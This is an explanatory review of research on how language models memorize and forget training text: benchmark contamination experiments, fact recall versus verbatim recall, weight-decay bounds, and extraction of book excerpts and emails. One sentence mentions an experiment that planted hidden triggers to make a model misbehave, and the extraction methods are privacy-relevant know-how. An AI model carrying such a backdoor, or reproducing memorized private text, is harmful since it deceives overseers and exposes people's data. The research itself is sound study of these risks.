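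If the copies of a text are more than τ steps apart, the model loses each gain before the next copy arrives, so the gains never accumulate. Chang and colleagues call this limit the learnability threshold and use it to explain why models struggle with rarely mentioned facts. For identical copies, τ is 25,000 steps, or about 105 billion tokens. But the researchers followed the passages for only about 1,600 steps after the last exposure, so a complete loss at 25,000 steps is an extrapolation. In Pythia, the average effect of training on a text faded for about that long and then levelled off, remaining above zero in the larger models.

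With batches of 128 sequences instead of 2,048, the immediate gains were larger and the estimated threshold fell to about 2.8 billion tokens. The threshold fell by a factor of 37 in tokens but only about 2.3 in steps, because each step contains a sixteenth as much text. The researchers also reset the optimizer for these runs, which disturbed the first steps. The Llama experiment also used batches of 128, so its immediate results may overstate the gains that would last in pretraining with larger batches.

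In *When to Review*, Atreya, Batra and colleagues (2026) found some direct evidence that timing matters. They adapted a method people use to schedule flashcards. The interval before a text returns grows as long as the model predicts the text well and drops to one step when the model does not. They trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on new Wikipedia text and allowed up to 20% old text in each batch. With this schedule, the model answered 49.0% of questions about the old text correctly, down from 54.3% before the update. Choosing old texts at random gave 25.2%, and always choosing the hardest gave 27.4%. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the schedule's advantage over random choice was 5.4 percentage points.

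This schedule is useful for updating a model, but it changes how often each text appears as well as when. Hard texts come back more often, so in an experiment on repetition, the number of repetitions would again depend on the kind of text. Natural corpora have a related problem. *LMEnt* (2025) reports that a fact's frequency does not by itself determine whether a model learns or forgets it, and names the time of the fact's first appearance as a possible confound.

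### Holding back whole events

Invented text has its own drawbacks. Chang and colleagues told GPT-4 to begin and end every sentence with the name of a person, place or other entity, which few real writers do. The tested words always come at the end of a sentence, so a model could improve on them by learning this pattern. *FictionalQA* criticizes the passages for their futuristic subjects and offers material that looks more like web text.

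The dataset's 100 invented events, such as the introduction of ice cream carts run by AI, mostly take place on Earth. GPT-4o described each event in 15 documents: news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate manuals and blog posts. It also wrote 7,500 questions, of which 3,036 were left after the researchers removed exact duplicates and questions that GPT-4o could answer without the documents. Getting a language model to invent many different things is difficult, so the events may share more names and phrases than the researchers wanted.

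They trained Llama and Gemma models on batches with about 5% invented text and divided the material in several ways:

- The document split holds back some documents about every event, so the model trains on all the events.
- The event split holds back every document about a third of the events.
- The style splits hold back one kind of document, such as all the news articles.

As the models could complete almost none of the texts before training, whatever they later reproduced came from the experiment.

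Loss on the training documents fell towards zero, while loss on the held-back documents first fell and then rose. At first, the models must have learned something that both sets share, such as style, vocabulary or facts. Later, they increasingly learned the exact wording of the training documents, which does not help predict other documents and eventually makes those predictions worse.

In the first phase, loss on the held-back documents fell almost as far in the event split, which held back whole events, as in the document split. If the models had mainly learned facts about particular events, the event split should have removed most of this improvement. Most of it must therefore have come from features common to all the events, with perhaps a small contribution from facts about particular ones.

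The researchers got a similar result when they tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on multiple-choice questions about the events, with four possible answers each, before and after training it on the event split.

| | Before | After | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events in the training data | 31.9% | 45.3% | 13.4 points |
| Held-back events | 30.5% | 43.4% | 12.9 points |

The rises in the first and second rows differ by only 0.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −3 to 4 even if each question counts as independent, so the first row is not good evidence that the model learned the facts. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary web text alone did not improve, so the invented documents caused the rise. The model seems to have learned from them what answers in this invented material look like.

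The wrong options were answers to other questions, and "Western and Eastern" appeared in almost a third of the lists, often where the question asked for a person. Some of the improvement came from the model no longer choosing that option. When the researchers left out those cases, the model still learned to answer 21% of the questions it had first got wrong about the training events and 19% of those about the held-back events.

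Such spillover may also have affected the Mars experiment, where all the passages had the same unusual style and the researchers kept none out of training. The jump after each exposure could include learning from the other passages in the same batch.

### Testing facts after every epoch

If a model's memory of wording and its knowledge of facts change differently during training, a falling loss is weak evidence that it is learning facts. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026) tested this by training three instruction-tuned models for ten epochs with LoRA on newer versions of about 9,200 Wikipedia pages that OLMo had trained on. After every epoch, they measured factual recall with the same set of questions, ten about each of 100 people and places.

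In OLMo, recall rose from 41% to 45% after two epochs and then fell to 35% after ten, while perplexity, a measure that moves with the loss, improved throughout. Recall in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model stayed close to its initial 52%. In the 1-billion-parameter model, it rose from 30% to 40% by the fourth epoch and stayed there. Only OLMo's recall rose and then fell over the ten epochs, but perplexity was a poor guide to recall in all three models.

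The decline was clearer in a run of 100 epochs on just the 100 main pages. The 1-billion-parameter model's recall peaked at 37–38% between epochs 3 and 5, then fell to 20–23%, below its starting level. Mousavi and colleagues interpret this as the model repeatedly overwriting what it has learned. But the model's accuracy on unrelated multiple-choice questions also fell, from 50% to below 30% within ten epochs. It may have lost some of its general ability to answer questions, which would lower measured recall even if it had kept the facts.

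Revised pages, unlike invented text, also contain facts the models may already know. Much of a new version repeats the old one, and the models could answer 30–52% of the questions before the experiment, so the score mixes new facts with old knowledge. As in the experiment with Nikkei articles, the number of exposures also rose with the total amount of training. Repeating the test with invented events, some of them held back, would separate these effects.

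### What verbatim recall says about knowledge

A model can learn the wording of a fact without being able to use the fact. In *FictionalQA*, models trained on structured lists of names, places and events learned the lists almost perfectly but improved the least on the questions.

*Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) compared fine-tuning on a repeated statement of a fact with fine-tuning on varied examples. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was taught twenty invented facts, one after another. One fact was that the metal Zorvathine melts when it gets cold enough. If asked whether a Zorvathine container can hold liquid nitrogen, a model that knows this fact should say no. Models trained on a repeated statement often restated the fact instead of answering such a question. Models trained on varied examples did this much less often.

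By the end of the sequence, models trained on repeated statements answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly, compared with 46% for models trained on varied examples. When a model failed every question about a repeated fact, the original statement still kept a median of 69% of its gain in log-probability, so a log-probability test would count the fact as largely retained. Accuracy on earlier facts depended most on how the model was trained on later ones. Switching that later training from repeated statements to varied examples raised accuracy on an earlier fact by about 38 points. Repeated statements also changed the parameters more, so the size of the updates may explain part of this difference.

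In one experiment, Lee and colleagues found the reverse when they replaced the source documents with the same amount of text in blog posts, textbook chapters and questions with answers about the same content. They resumed an OLMo-2 model's original training with batches of 1,024.

| Training text | Log-probability of stated facts | Multiple-choice accuracy on facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | −16.30 | 34.3% |
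| Identical copies of the source | −10.00 | 37.2% |
| Rewritten versions only | −11.99 | 42.3% |

Models trained on the rewritten versions were worse at predicting the tested phrases, which came word for word from the source, but better at choosing the right answer. A model that had never trained on the source could therefore choose the right answer about its facts more often than one that had trained on it repeatedly.

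An experiment that measures only verbatim recall therefore supports conclusions only about wording. The 47% and 67% match rates in the 70-billion-parameter Llama models do not show what share of the facts in those articles the models could use, and the low rates in the smaller models do not show that they learned no facts. Copyright questions often depend on wording, but a model can breach privacy by answering a question about someone's medical history, even if it cannot recite the source.

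Researchers can also isolate the effect of wording by keeping the content constant. *Hubble* (2025) inserts one of two paraphrases into the training data and then tests which one the model assigns a higher probability. Both have the same meaning, so knowing the fact alone does not favor either one.

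## Benchmark questions repeated up to 144 times and then forgotten

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that developers use to compare models. If the questions and answers occur in the training data, a model can answer from memory, and its score no longer shows how well it would do on new questions. Researchers call this test-set contamination. Many benchmarks are multiple choice, so a model can benefit from far less exposure than it would need to recite the text.

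In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) measured how much repeating benchmark questions in the training data raises a model's score and how long the advantage lasts. They found that even a very large advantage can disappear if the model then trains on enough new text.

### Five buckets of questions

The researchers combined seven multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU (school and university subjects), HellaSwag (how a described scene continues) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage). They divided the questions into five buckets with the same mix of benchmarks and trained models of 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters from scratch on educational web pages. They kept one bucket of 10,000 questions out of the training data as a control. They added the questions in the other four buckets 4, 12, 36 or 144 times each, always with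 the correct answer and at random positions. They give the third number as 36 when describing the method but as 32 in the results. They did not include a bucket of questions added only once because a single copy often changed accuracy by only one or two percentage points, about as much as the statistical error.

They took a model's choice to be the answer it gave the highest probability. They then measured the difference in accuracy between each bucket and the control set.

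This difference measures memorization of the test rather than skill. Training on thousands of questions might also teach a model how benchmarks phrase their answers, or facts that help with other questions. But those gains would raise accuracy on the control set too, so the subtraction removes them. Here they were small. On 10,000 questions that were new to both models, a model trained on enough copies of the benchmark questions to reach over 97% accuracy on them scored 42.2%, and a model trained on none scored 41.9%.

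Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, tested the same point with competition mathematics, where a model has to write out a solution. They trained separate models on different numbers of copies of the 5,000-problem MATH test set, up to 3,162. Scores jumped at around 100 copies. When they reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell to the level of uncontaminated models. However, the models had at most 344 million parameters and solved almost none of the altered problems, regardless of the number of copies, so the test could easily have missed a small gain in skill.

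Schaeffer and colleagues call the design with several doses in one run "cheaper but messier" than separate models, but its control questions also capture what a model learns from the other questions, a check the separate models lack. A single copy of the test set pushed most models' loss on it below the estimated limit for unlimited training on clean text. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that this may contradict the conclusion of Huang, Yang and Potts that memorization after one exposure is an illusion. But one copy contains 5,000 solutions in similar notation, so a model could predict any one of them better because it had trained on the others. Measuring the loss on MATH problems left out of the same run would show how much of the improvement came from training on similar solutions.

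### Accuracy by dose

The table shows the accuracy that Bordt and colleagues found in each bucket.

| Parameters | Control set | 4 exposures | 12 exposures | 32 exposures | 144 exposures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 80.7% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 89.2% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 93.0% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 91.9% | 95.4% |

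Four exposures to the benchmark questions raised the smallest model's score by 6 points and the largest model's by 16. After 144 exposures, the smallest model had gained more, 54 points against 43, because the largest started with a higher score and had less room to improve. Four exposures closed 10% of the gap to a perfect score in the smallest model and 32% in the largest, while 144 exposures closed 94% and 90%.

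The larger models in the table also trained on more text, because each got the compute-optimal amount, which gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. Training takes roughly 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, so the same computation can train a large model on little text or a small model on much text. The developers of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, estimated that N and D should grow at the same rate, with about 20 tokens per parameter. Developers now often use far more tokens per parameter because smaller models are cheaper to run. OLMo-7B trained on 17.5 times the compute-optimal amount and Llama 3 70B on more than ten times.

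Bordt and colleagues varied model size and the amount of training text separately. When every model trained on 7 billion tokens, the gain from four exposures rose from 5 points at 124 million parameters to 20 points at 1.6 billion. They then kept the size at 124 million parameters and trained for longer. Twelve exposures gave an advantage of 18 points at twice the compute-optimal amount of text and no detectable advantage at fifteen times that amount. The decline was not perfectly regular, since the table shows an advantage of only 15 points at the compute-optimal amount.

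A longer run spreads the same exposures further apart and leaves more training after the last one. If 12 exposures fall at random positions, on average one thirteenth of the run comes after the last exposure. For the 124-million-parameter model, that is about 0.4 billion tokens in the shorter run and 2.9 billion in the longer one, which is more than the 2.5 billion tokens in an entire compute-optimal run.

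### After the repetition stops

Bordt and colleagues observed forgetting directly by placing all the exposures in one early stretch of a long training run. The 124-million-parameter model trained first on a compute-optimal amount of text, then on an equal amount that included the questions, and then on web pages alone. After one further compute-optimal amount, the model still scored higher on every bucket than on the control set. After five, they found no difference in accuracy, even for questions with 144 exposures.

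The model forgot completely only if the later text was new. When the researchers repeated the same 100 million tokens, the advantage in loss levelled off above zero. This may explain why earlier studies, which often trained for many epochs on one dataset, found that some examples were never forgotten. In *Hubble*, memorization of inserted texts also peaked and then declined once the insertions stopped.

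Bordt and colleagues also compared questions spread over a whole run by their average position. Questions that appeared mostly early had the smallest advantage, as expected, but questions with an average position near the middle had a larger advantage than questions that appeared mostly late. The researchers suggest that spaced repetition helps a model remember. A falling learning rate could also explain the result, because it weakens late exposures. The comparison doesn't isolate spacing, since exposures clustered in the middle of the run also have an average position there.

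A model can forget the solutions to particular test problems while getting better at that kind of problem. Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their contaminated models on the separate MATH training set. This raised the loss on the test problems in models whose pretraining data included more than ten copies of the test set, but in 14 of 17 conditions it lowered the loss on versions of the problems with changed numbers.

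### Continued pretraining of OLMo-7B

Bordt and colleagues used continued pretraining to test a larger model. They took the OLMo-7B checkpoint from step 300,000, added every question from four of the benchmarks to the training data four times, and then continued training on ordinary data. Accuracy rose by 17 points on average, but 87% of the gain had disappeared after 25,000 more steps. On WinoGrande and ARC-Easy, accuracy no longer differed significantly from the level before contamination, while about 2 points of the gain remained on HellaSwag and PiQA (questions about everyday physical tasks).

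Chang and colleagues extrapolated from results on invented passages that a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model would lose all the gain from identical copies after about 25,000 steps. The 13% left here is close to that prediction, although accuracy may not fade at the same rate as the log-probability they measured.

The researchers inserted the complete benchmarks, which left no control questions, so their baseline was the checkpoint's own accuracy before contamination. Some of the initial 17-point gain may have come from general familiarity with the format, as with the held-out events in *FictionalQA*, and the model could have lost that familiarity afterwards. Ordinary training would probably also have improved the original model over 25,000 steps, so the remaining advantage over an uncontaminated model could be even smaller than the measured one. Holding back a tenth of each benchmark would have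 controlled for both effects.

A 1-billion-parameter OLMo model forgot faster, losing 96% of its 15-point gain within about 3,500 steps. Stretching its forgetting curve by a factor of 5.9, the ratio of the two models' parameter counts, made it closely match the larger model's curve. This suggests that the text needed for forgetting grows in proportion to model size, but two models are not enough to establish a law.

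### What weight decay can bound

Nobody can afford to repeat this experiment on a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, so Bordt and colleagues looked for a limit that they could calculate from the training settings. As in the formula of Bergsma and colleagues, with learning rate η and decay strength λ, the share of an update from step s that weight decay leaves in the parameters at step t is

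w = (1 − ηₛ₊₁λ) × … × (1 − ηₜλ)

Because 1 − x is never larger than e⁻ˣ, this share falls below any chosen value ε once

t − s ≥ ln(1/ε) / (λη̄)

where η̄ is the average learning rate over those steps. With λ = 0.1 and η̄ = 3 × 10⁻⁴, for example, less than 5% of an update is left after about 100,000 steps.

The researchers then continued training the contaminated 124-million-parameter model with four values of λ. Stronger decay made it forget faster, and in each case the advantage in loss shrank faster than w. They therefore propose w as an upper limit on what a model retains. The OLMo-7B result fits this limit, since at the same example values 47% of an update would remain after 25,000 steps, but only 13% of the accuracy gain did. For complete training runs, they estimate that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the data from the first 40% of its training, and Llama 3 405B the data from the first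 10%. The Llama estimate assumes a decay of 0.1.

The formula limits only the direct contribution of an update. An early update also influences every later one, because later gradients depend on the parameters it changed. No one has proved that this indirect influence fades at the same rate, and the evidence that it does comes mainly from one small model.

Weight decay is not the main cause of forgetting in these experiments. Without weight decay (λ = 0), w stays at 1, yet the small model still forgot most of what it had learned. It forgot somewhat more slowly, and the questions with 144 exposures still had a statistically significant advantage after five further compute-optimal amounts of text. Training on new text must therefore overwrite much of the earlier learning.

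The estimate for Llama 3 405B also applies only to texts that did not appear again later in training. Wikipedia articles probably did, directly or as copies on other websites, so the estimate does not conflict with the model's recall of control articles in the Wikipedia experiment.

### Questions that give away other answers

Bordt and colleagues found near-duplicates in all the benchmarks they used, which made spillover between buckets a particular risk. PiQA has two questions about how to close a cabinet, with the answers "push the door shut" and "shut the door". A question in ARC-Easy about a toy boat and one in MMLU have the same answer, that waves transfer energy. If one of the pair is in the bucket with 144 exposures and the other is in the control set, the model effectively trains on a control question. Near copies of ordinary text can cause the same problem.

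The researchers combined each question with its correct answer and compared the resulting texts by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into another. They divided this distance by the length of the text and, when the result fell below a threshold, removed one of the two questions at random. The filter discarded more than half of roughly 122,000 questions, including 29,756 of the 33,410 from Social IQa, a benchmark about social situations. Some of the discarded questions were not true duplicates, because the researchers set strict thresholds to be safe.

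A character-based filter cannot catch every rewording, but any remaining leaks should have raised the heavily contaminated model's score on the 10,000 new questions above the clean model's. The two scores differed by 0.3 points, which rules out large leaks in that model. Larger models may benefit more from related questions. Bordt and colleagues cite a study in which training on reworded questions raised the accuracy of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model by more than 20 points.

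### Ten experiments in one training run

Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated the contamination experiment as one of ten in a single training run. Others used arithmetic problems, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and planted strings for measuring privacy leaks. Together, the ten experiments changed 3.7 billion of the 210 billion training tokens, or 1.8%.

They made a control model from an existing run, OLMo-2-1B, instead of training one from scratch. Their own 1.5-billion-parameter model started with the same random parameters as OLMo-2-1B and received the same batches in the same order, apart from the experimental texts. The original run continued for much longer, so they took its checkpoint from step 90,000 and lowered the learning rate to zero over 10,000 steps, exactly as in their own run. On held-out benchmark questions, the model trained with the experimental texts scored 55.2%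 and the control scored 55.5%. Their full run took 15 days on a single machine with eight GPUs.

In the check for interactions between the experiments, one experiment's data made up about 1% of the text for 100 steps. No interactions appeared in models of 7 and 13 billion parameters either. At 5% experimental data, general performance began to suffer slightly. A 100-step test could miss interactions that build up over 100,000 steps.

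The run used seven times the compute-optimal amount of text. Four exposures to the benchmark questions, spread evenly, raised accuracy by about one point, and 144 exposures raised it by 19 points. In a compute-optimal model of similar size, the gains were 16 and 43 points. The run's newer model also had a different architecture and question format, but its smaller gains are consistent with forgetting.

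Another of the ten experiments helps explain the delay that Huang, Yang and Potts saw in Pythia, where recall peaked 25 to 100 steps after an exposure. Bordt and Pawelczyk replaced whole batches at several points in training and found that the loss on a replacement batch was lowest about 25 steps after the model trained on it. They had not reset the optimizer, so a delay of this length can occur without the disturbance a reset causes. The loss then returned to the level of the model that had never seen the batch.

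### Buckets that differ in difficulty

Bordt and Pawelczyk also repeated the test in which exposures stop early. After training on five more compute-optimal amounts of text, questions with 144 exposures still had a statistically significant advantage. They describe this as matching the original study, although that study reported no remaining difference in accuracy. More surprisingly, questions with four exposures also had a significant advantage, while questions with intermediate numbers of exposures did not.

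Forgetting cannot easily explain why the effect of four exposures would last longer than that of twelve. The researchers suspect that the bucket with four exposures contained easier questions. Giving every bucket the same mix of benchmarks does not prevent this, because questions within a benchmark also differ in difficulty. The result could also be due to chance, since the researchers used 90% confidence intervals, and four independent comparisons at that level have about a 34% probability of producing at least one false alarm. Testing the control model, which never trained on the inserted questions, on the same buckets would help decide between the two explanations. If it also did better on the bucket with four exposures, that bucket was easier from the start.

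*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) used 2,048 invented programming tasks, each with four possible answers. The correct answer depended only on an arbitrary entry in a private list, so skill could not help. For each model and programming language, Singh trained two adapters (small sets of added parameters) on opposite halves of the tasks, repeating each training record 32 times. This gave every task one result with exposure and one without, so neither easier tasks nor a better adapter could distort the comparison.

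Accuracy without exposure was about 25%, as expected from guessing, and exposure raised it by 3.2 to 10.7 points. The experiment used fine-tuning rather than continued pretraining, and the numbers do not apply to ordinary benchmark questions. Singh also used only one random seed, so the confidence intervals do not include variation between training runs.

### Verbatim text after 30 billion further tokens

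A study from June 2026 appears to contradict the claim that models forget quickly. Barmina and colleagues compared two models, Comma and DFM Decoder. Comma has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens of mostly English, openly licensed text. Danish developers made DFM Decoder by training Comma on 30 billion more tokens. The researchers gave both models the first 50 tokens of 1,000 documents from Comma's training corpus. The share of outputs with at least 50 consecutive tokens from anywhere in that corpus fell only from 13.6% for Comma to 11.4% for DFM Decoder. The share that correctly continued the document in the prompt for 50 tokens barely changed, from 2.15% to 1.93%.

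One reason is that a third of the new training data, about 10 billion tokens, came from Comma's original corpus of 464 billion tokens. If the developers sampled evenly, a text with a single copy had about a 2% chance of appearing again, so most rare texts would not have been repeated. A licence with 150 copies would have appeared about three more times. The median number of copies among the long matches that Comma produced from these prompts was 25, so repeated exposure probably protected some of them but not all.

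The learning rate was also low, at 10⁻⁵ or less throughout, and smaller updates overwrite less of what the model has already learned. The additional training took about 76,000 steps, three times as many as the OLMo-7B test, but with a weight decay of 0.1 these steps would shrink an old update by no more than about 7%. Weight decay therefore gives no reason to expect much forgetting here.

The two studies also started measuring at different times. Bordt and colleagues started right after the exposures, when the advantage was greatest and fell fastest. The texts that Comma could still reproduce had already remained memorized through whatever training followed their last appearance. For a text last seen 500 billion tokens earlier, training on 30 billion more tokens increases the time since that appearance by only 6%.

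Finally, accuracy and verbatim recall can fade at different rates. After four exposures, the correct answer to a benchmark question may be only slightly more probable than the next best, so a small drop in its probability is enough to change the model's choice. A model that has memorized a licence almost perfectly can assign a lower probability to every token and still reproduce it word for word. But long texts can also be more fragile than single choices, because small drops at each token add up. Which measure fades first depends on how far above each measure's threshold the model started.

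No version of Comma was trained for the same number of steps on entirely new text, or at a higher learning rate, so the comparison cannot separate these explanations. The change of language is another possible explanation, because DFM Decoder mostly writes Danish when it has no prompt. Still, the result does limit how widely the benchmark findings apply. Bordt and colleagues warn against applying them to privacy, since models may forget random strings and other unique information at a different rate than benchmark questions.

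## Book excerpts repeated up to 128 times and tested from different starting points

Xu and colleagues tested verbatim recall of excerpts from out-of-copyright books, varying where in the text the prompt began, how long it was and how they scored the output. Their largest model recited many excerpts almost in full when the prompt began with the excerpt's first token. It recalled far less when the prompt began slightly later, although it had trained on the excerpts just as often.

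### Books mixed with web pages, and books alone

The excerpts were 8,192 tokens long, the most text the models could process at once (their context window). Xu and colleagues put 500 randomly chosen excerpts in each bucket and repeated them a set number of times per bucket, from 1 to 128. They mixed the copies into the web pages used to train their models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, so one run per model size covered every number of repetitions. Every excerpt appeared at least once, so the experiment had no control set, and they used pairs of unrelated passages as the baseline.

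They also trained a 1-billion-parameter model for 80 epochs on 10,000 excerpts alone, a larger version of the 100-article test by Hans and colleagues. As in the experiment with Nikkei articles, the number of exposures to each excerpt rose in step with the total amount of training. The copies were also closer together, since one epoch was about 82 million tokens, while copies of an excerpt with 128 exposures in the mixed run were about 650 million tokens apart on average. The books-only run shows what a small model can memorize when it has little else to learn, but the mixed run is the better guide to how the number of exposures affects memorization in pretraining.

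### How the test works

1. The researchers take an excerpt and skip a chosen number of tokens at the start. This number is the offset.
2. They give the model the next 50 to 5,000 tokens, the prefix, as its prompt.
3. The model continues by greedy decoding, which means that the software always adds the most probable next token.
4. The researchers compare the output with the suffix, the text that follows the prefix in the book. The suffixes were 50 to 8,000 tokens long.

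An exact match allows no wrong token, while ROUGE-L also gives credit for matching tokens with gaps between them. A third measure counts only the longest unbroken run of tokens the two texts share. Suppose each word is one token and the book continues "She closed the door and walked slowly into the rain".

| Output | Exact match | ROUGE-L | Longest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| She closed the gate and walked slowly into the rain | 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
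| He opened the window and looked out at the rain | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The first output is a near copy with one wrong word, but it gets the same exact match score as the second. The second output scores 0.4 on ROUGE-L because it shares "the", "and", "the" and "rain". Overlap like this is why unrelated passages score about 0.18 rather than zero in the book tests.

If a model recites 250 tokens perfectly and then writes 250 tokens of unrelated text, its ROUGE-L is about 0.59.

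A bucket's average score is harder to interpret. After 16 exposures, the 8-billion-parameter model had an average ROUGE-L of 0.37. It may have reproduced about 23% of the excerpts perfectly and none of the others, or roughly the first quarter of every excerpt. Publishing each excerpt's score would show which happened.

### Recall from the first token

Xu and colleagues looked for the longest suffix that each model could reproduce without error from a prompt of only 50 tokens at an offset of zero. The table lists the length of that suffix and how many of the 500 excerpts reached it.

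| Exposures | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | none | none | 50 tokens (2 excerpts) |
| 16 | 50 tokens (1) | 500 tokens (4) | 5,000 tokens (2) |
| 32 | 3,000 tokens (1) | 7,000 tokens (1) | 8,000 tokens (46) |
| 64 | 5,000 tokens (1) | 7,000 tokens (3) | 8,000 tokens (131) |
| 128 | 7,000 tokens (1) | 8,000 tokens (3) | 8,000 tokens (248) |

After 128 exposures, the 8-billion-parameter model could recite 8,000 tokens (roughly 6,000 words) from each of almost half the excerpts. With fewer than eight exposures, no model reproduced more than 50 tokens exactly. If none of 500 excerpts passes a test, the true rate is probably below 0.6%. This is consistent with the results for the Llama models of up to 13 billion parameters, which memorized under 1% of Wikipedia articles after six passes.

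The counts understate the smallest model's recall because they include only the excerpts that reached the maximum length. That model's average ROUGE-L on 500-token suffixes was 0.25 after 32 exposures, 0.52 after 64 and 0.74 after 128. For the largest model, the averages were 0.71, 0.89 and 0.97.

### Starting further into the excerpt

Recall dropped sharply in all three models when the prompt started later. In one example with 128 exposures, the 1-billion-parameter model reproduced a 500-token suffix almost perfectly at offset 0. At offset 128, it got only the first few tokens right, and at offset 2,048 it reproduced only scattered fragments. The model trained only on books showed the same decline, so mixing the excerpts with web pages did not cause the decline.

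The offset also changed the effect of model size. At offsets of 64 and 128, the 3-billion-parameter model recalled slightly more than the 8-billion-parameter model. A researcher who tested only these starting points would conclude that memorization stops growing with size.

When prompts began at the first token, short ones produced the most recall in the two smaller models, while the largest model did about equally well with short and long ones. At later starting points, longer prompts improved recall in every model but never fully made up for the recall lost by starting later. Many earlier studies had found that longer prompts increase recall, but these results suggest that the effect depends on where the prompt begins.

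Xu and colleagues argue that the models use the first tokens in the window as an anchor for retrieving the rest. The opening words must be enough to serve as this anchor, because a 1-billion-parameter model trained without access to the special token that usually marks the start of a document recalled about as much from offset 0.

It is less clear that position itself causes the drop. Starting the prompt at token 128 removes the text that always came before it in training and moves the remaining text to the front of the window. Putting 128 tokens of unrelated text before the prompt would restore its position but not the missing text, which would help separate the two explanations.

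### When a memorized bucket looks unmemorized

In a further experiment, Xu and colleagues replaced the first 4,000 tokens of each excerpt with text from other books and repeated only the rest. They then prompted the models with 500 tokens from the repeated part. The 8-billion-parameter model's average ROUGE-L was 0.176 after one exposure and 0.181 after 128, both at the level of unrelated text.

The model's perplexity on the same suffixes fell from 82 to 3.6. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A value of 82 means the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 82 equally likely tokens. Repetition greatly improved its predictions, even though the extraction test showed no effect of the number of repetitions.

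Xu and colleagues propose placing sensitive text deep in the window to protect it from extraction. But their prompts contained only the repeated part, without the 4,000 tokens of other text that preceded it in training. Adding such text might restore some recall, so the low scores do not show that the passages are safe from every prompt.

The same thing could happen by accident in a bucket experiment. Training software often packs several short documents into one window, so a repeated article may follow different text each time. If the researchers prompt the model with the article alone, they may find no exact matches and conclude that repetition had no effect. A comparison between doses would also be misleading if high-dose articles appeared at the start of a window more often than low-dose ones.

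In the Wikipedia experiment, every article had at least as many tokens as the window. If each copy started a new window, the prompts began at the most favourable point, and the match rates of 47% and 67% in the 70-billion-parameter models may be higher than prompts from the middle of an article would give. The developers of *Apertus* reused the bucket design but started training with windows of only 4,096 tokens. If the excerpts were split across windows or came after other text in the same window, that may have helped to keep the scores low, in addition to goldfish loss.

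Recall of strongly memorized books depends less on the starting point. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, moved a 50-token prompt through whole books in steps of ten characters, because they did not know how developers had divided the books into training sequences. By this test, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model had memorized almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. It could also write out nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel when prompted with only the first few words. The training data probably contains many copies and quotations of popular books, starting at different points, which would teach a model to continue them from almost anywhere.

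### The probability of the whole continuation

Xu and colleagues tested only greedy decoding, which can miss a memorized text because of a single token. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. The model's first choice was correct for 36 tokens, but the next correct token was its second choice, so greedy decoding took the wrong token and the output diverged from the original. Chat services usually draw tokens at random according to their probabilities, and with such sampling the model would write the entire 50-token continuation correctly 16.2% of the time.

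Probabilistic extraction measures this chance directly. For a prefix x and a suffix of m tokens s₁, …, sₘ, it is

p = P(s₁ | x) × P(s₂ | x, s₁) × … × P(sₘ | x, s₁, …, sₘ₋₁)

Since the researchers already know the suffix, the model can process the whole text in one pass and give all these probabilities at once, without generating anything. The number of attempts needed to obtain the suffix at least once with probability q is

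n ≥ log(1 − q) / log(1 − p)

With p = 0.162, a 90% chance takes 14 attempts.

Hayes and colleagues applied both tests to 10,000 emails from the company Enron in Pythia's training data. The 2.8-billion-parameter model reproduced 1.3% of the continuations with greedy decoding and 9.04% with unlimited attempts. The choice of test could also reverse a comparison between models. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy extraction rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, but a lower rate under probabilistic extraction.

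With unlimited attempts, lucky guesses would also count, so the researchers compared the results with those for emails the model had not trained on. With 500,000 attempts and a required success probability of 90%, the rates were 4.4% for the Enron emails and 0.3% for the unseen emails. But the unseen emails came from a collection built for testing spam filters and may be harder to predict than office correspondence. Enron emails held back at random would have been a better control.

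Cooper and colleagues counted a 50-token suffix as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, which requires a geometric mean probability of about 87% per token. In books published after Llama 3.1's training, only copyright notices and popular quotations passed this threshold.

In a bucket experiment, researchers can use p to detect partial effects. If four exposures raise the probability of a suffix from one in a billion to one in ten thousand, greedy decoding will probably still fail to produce it, but p rises by a factor of 100,000. Researchers lose this advantage if they report only the share of texts above a threshold. In the experiment with replaced openings, a perplexity of 3.6 corresponds to a probability of about 10⁻²⁸ for 50 tokens, so a threshold of 0.1% would also have missed the effect.

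Probabilistic extraction still requires every token to be right. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) also counts near copies by adding their probabilities. For a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 1 model produced the exact text with probability 14.3%. The slightly different version chosen by greedy decoding had probability 14.8%, and a third version had 6.7%, so the total probability of an exact or near copy was at least 35.8%.

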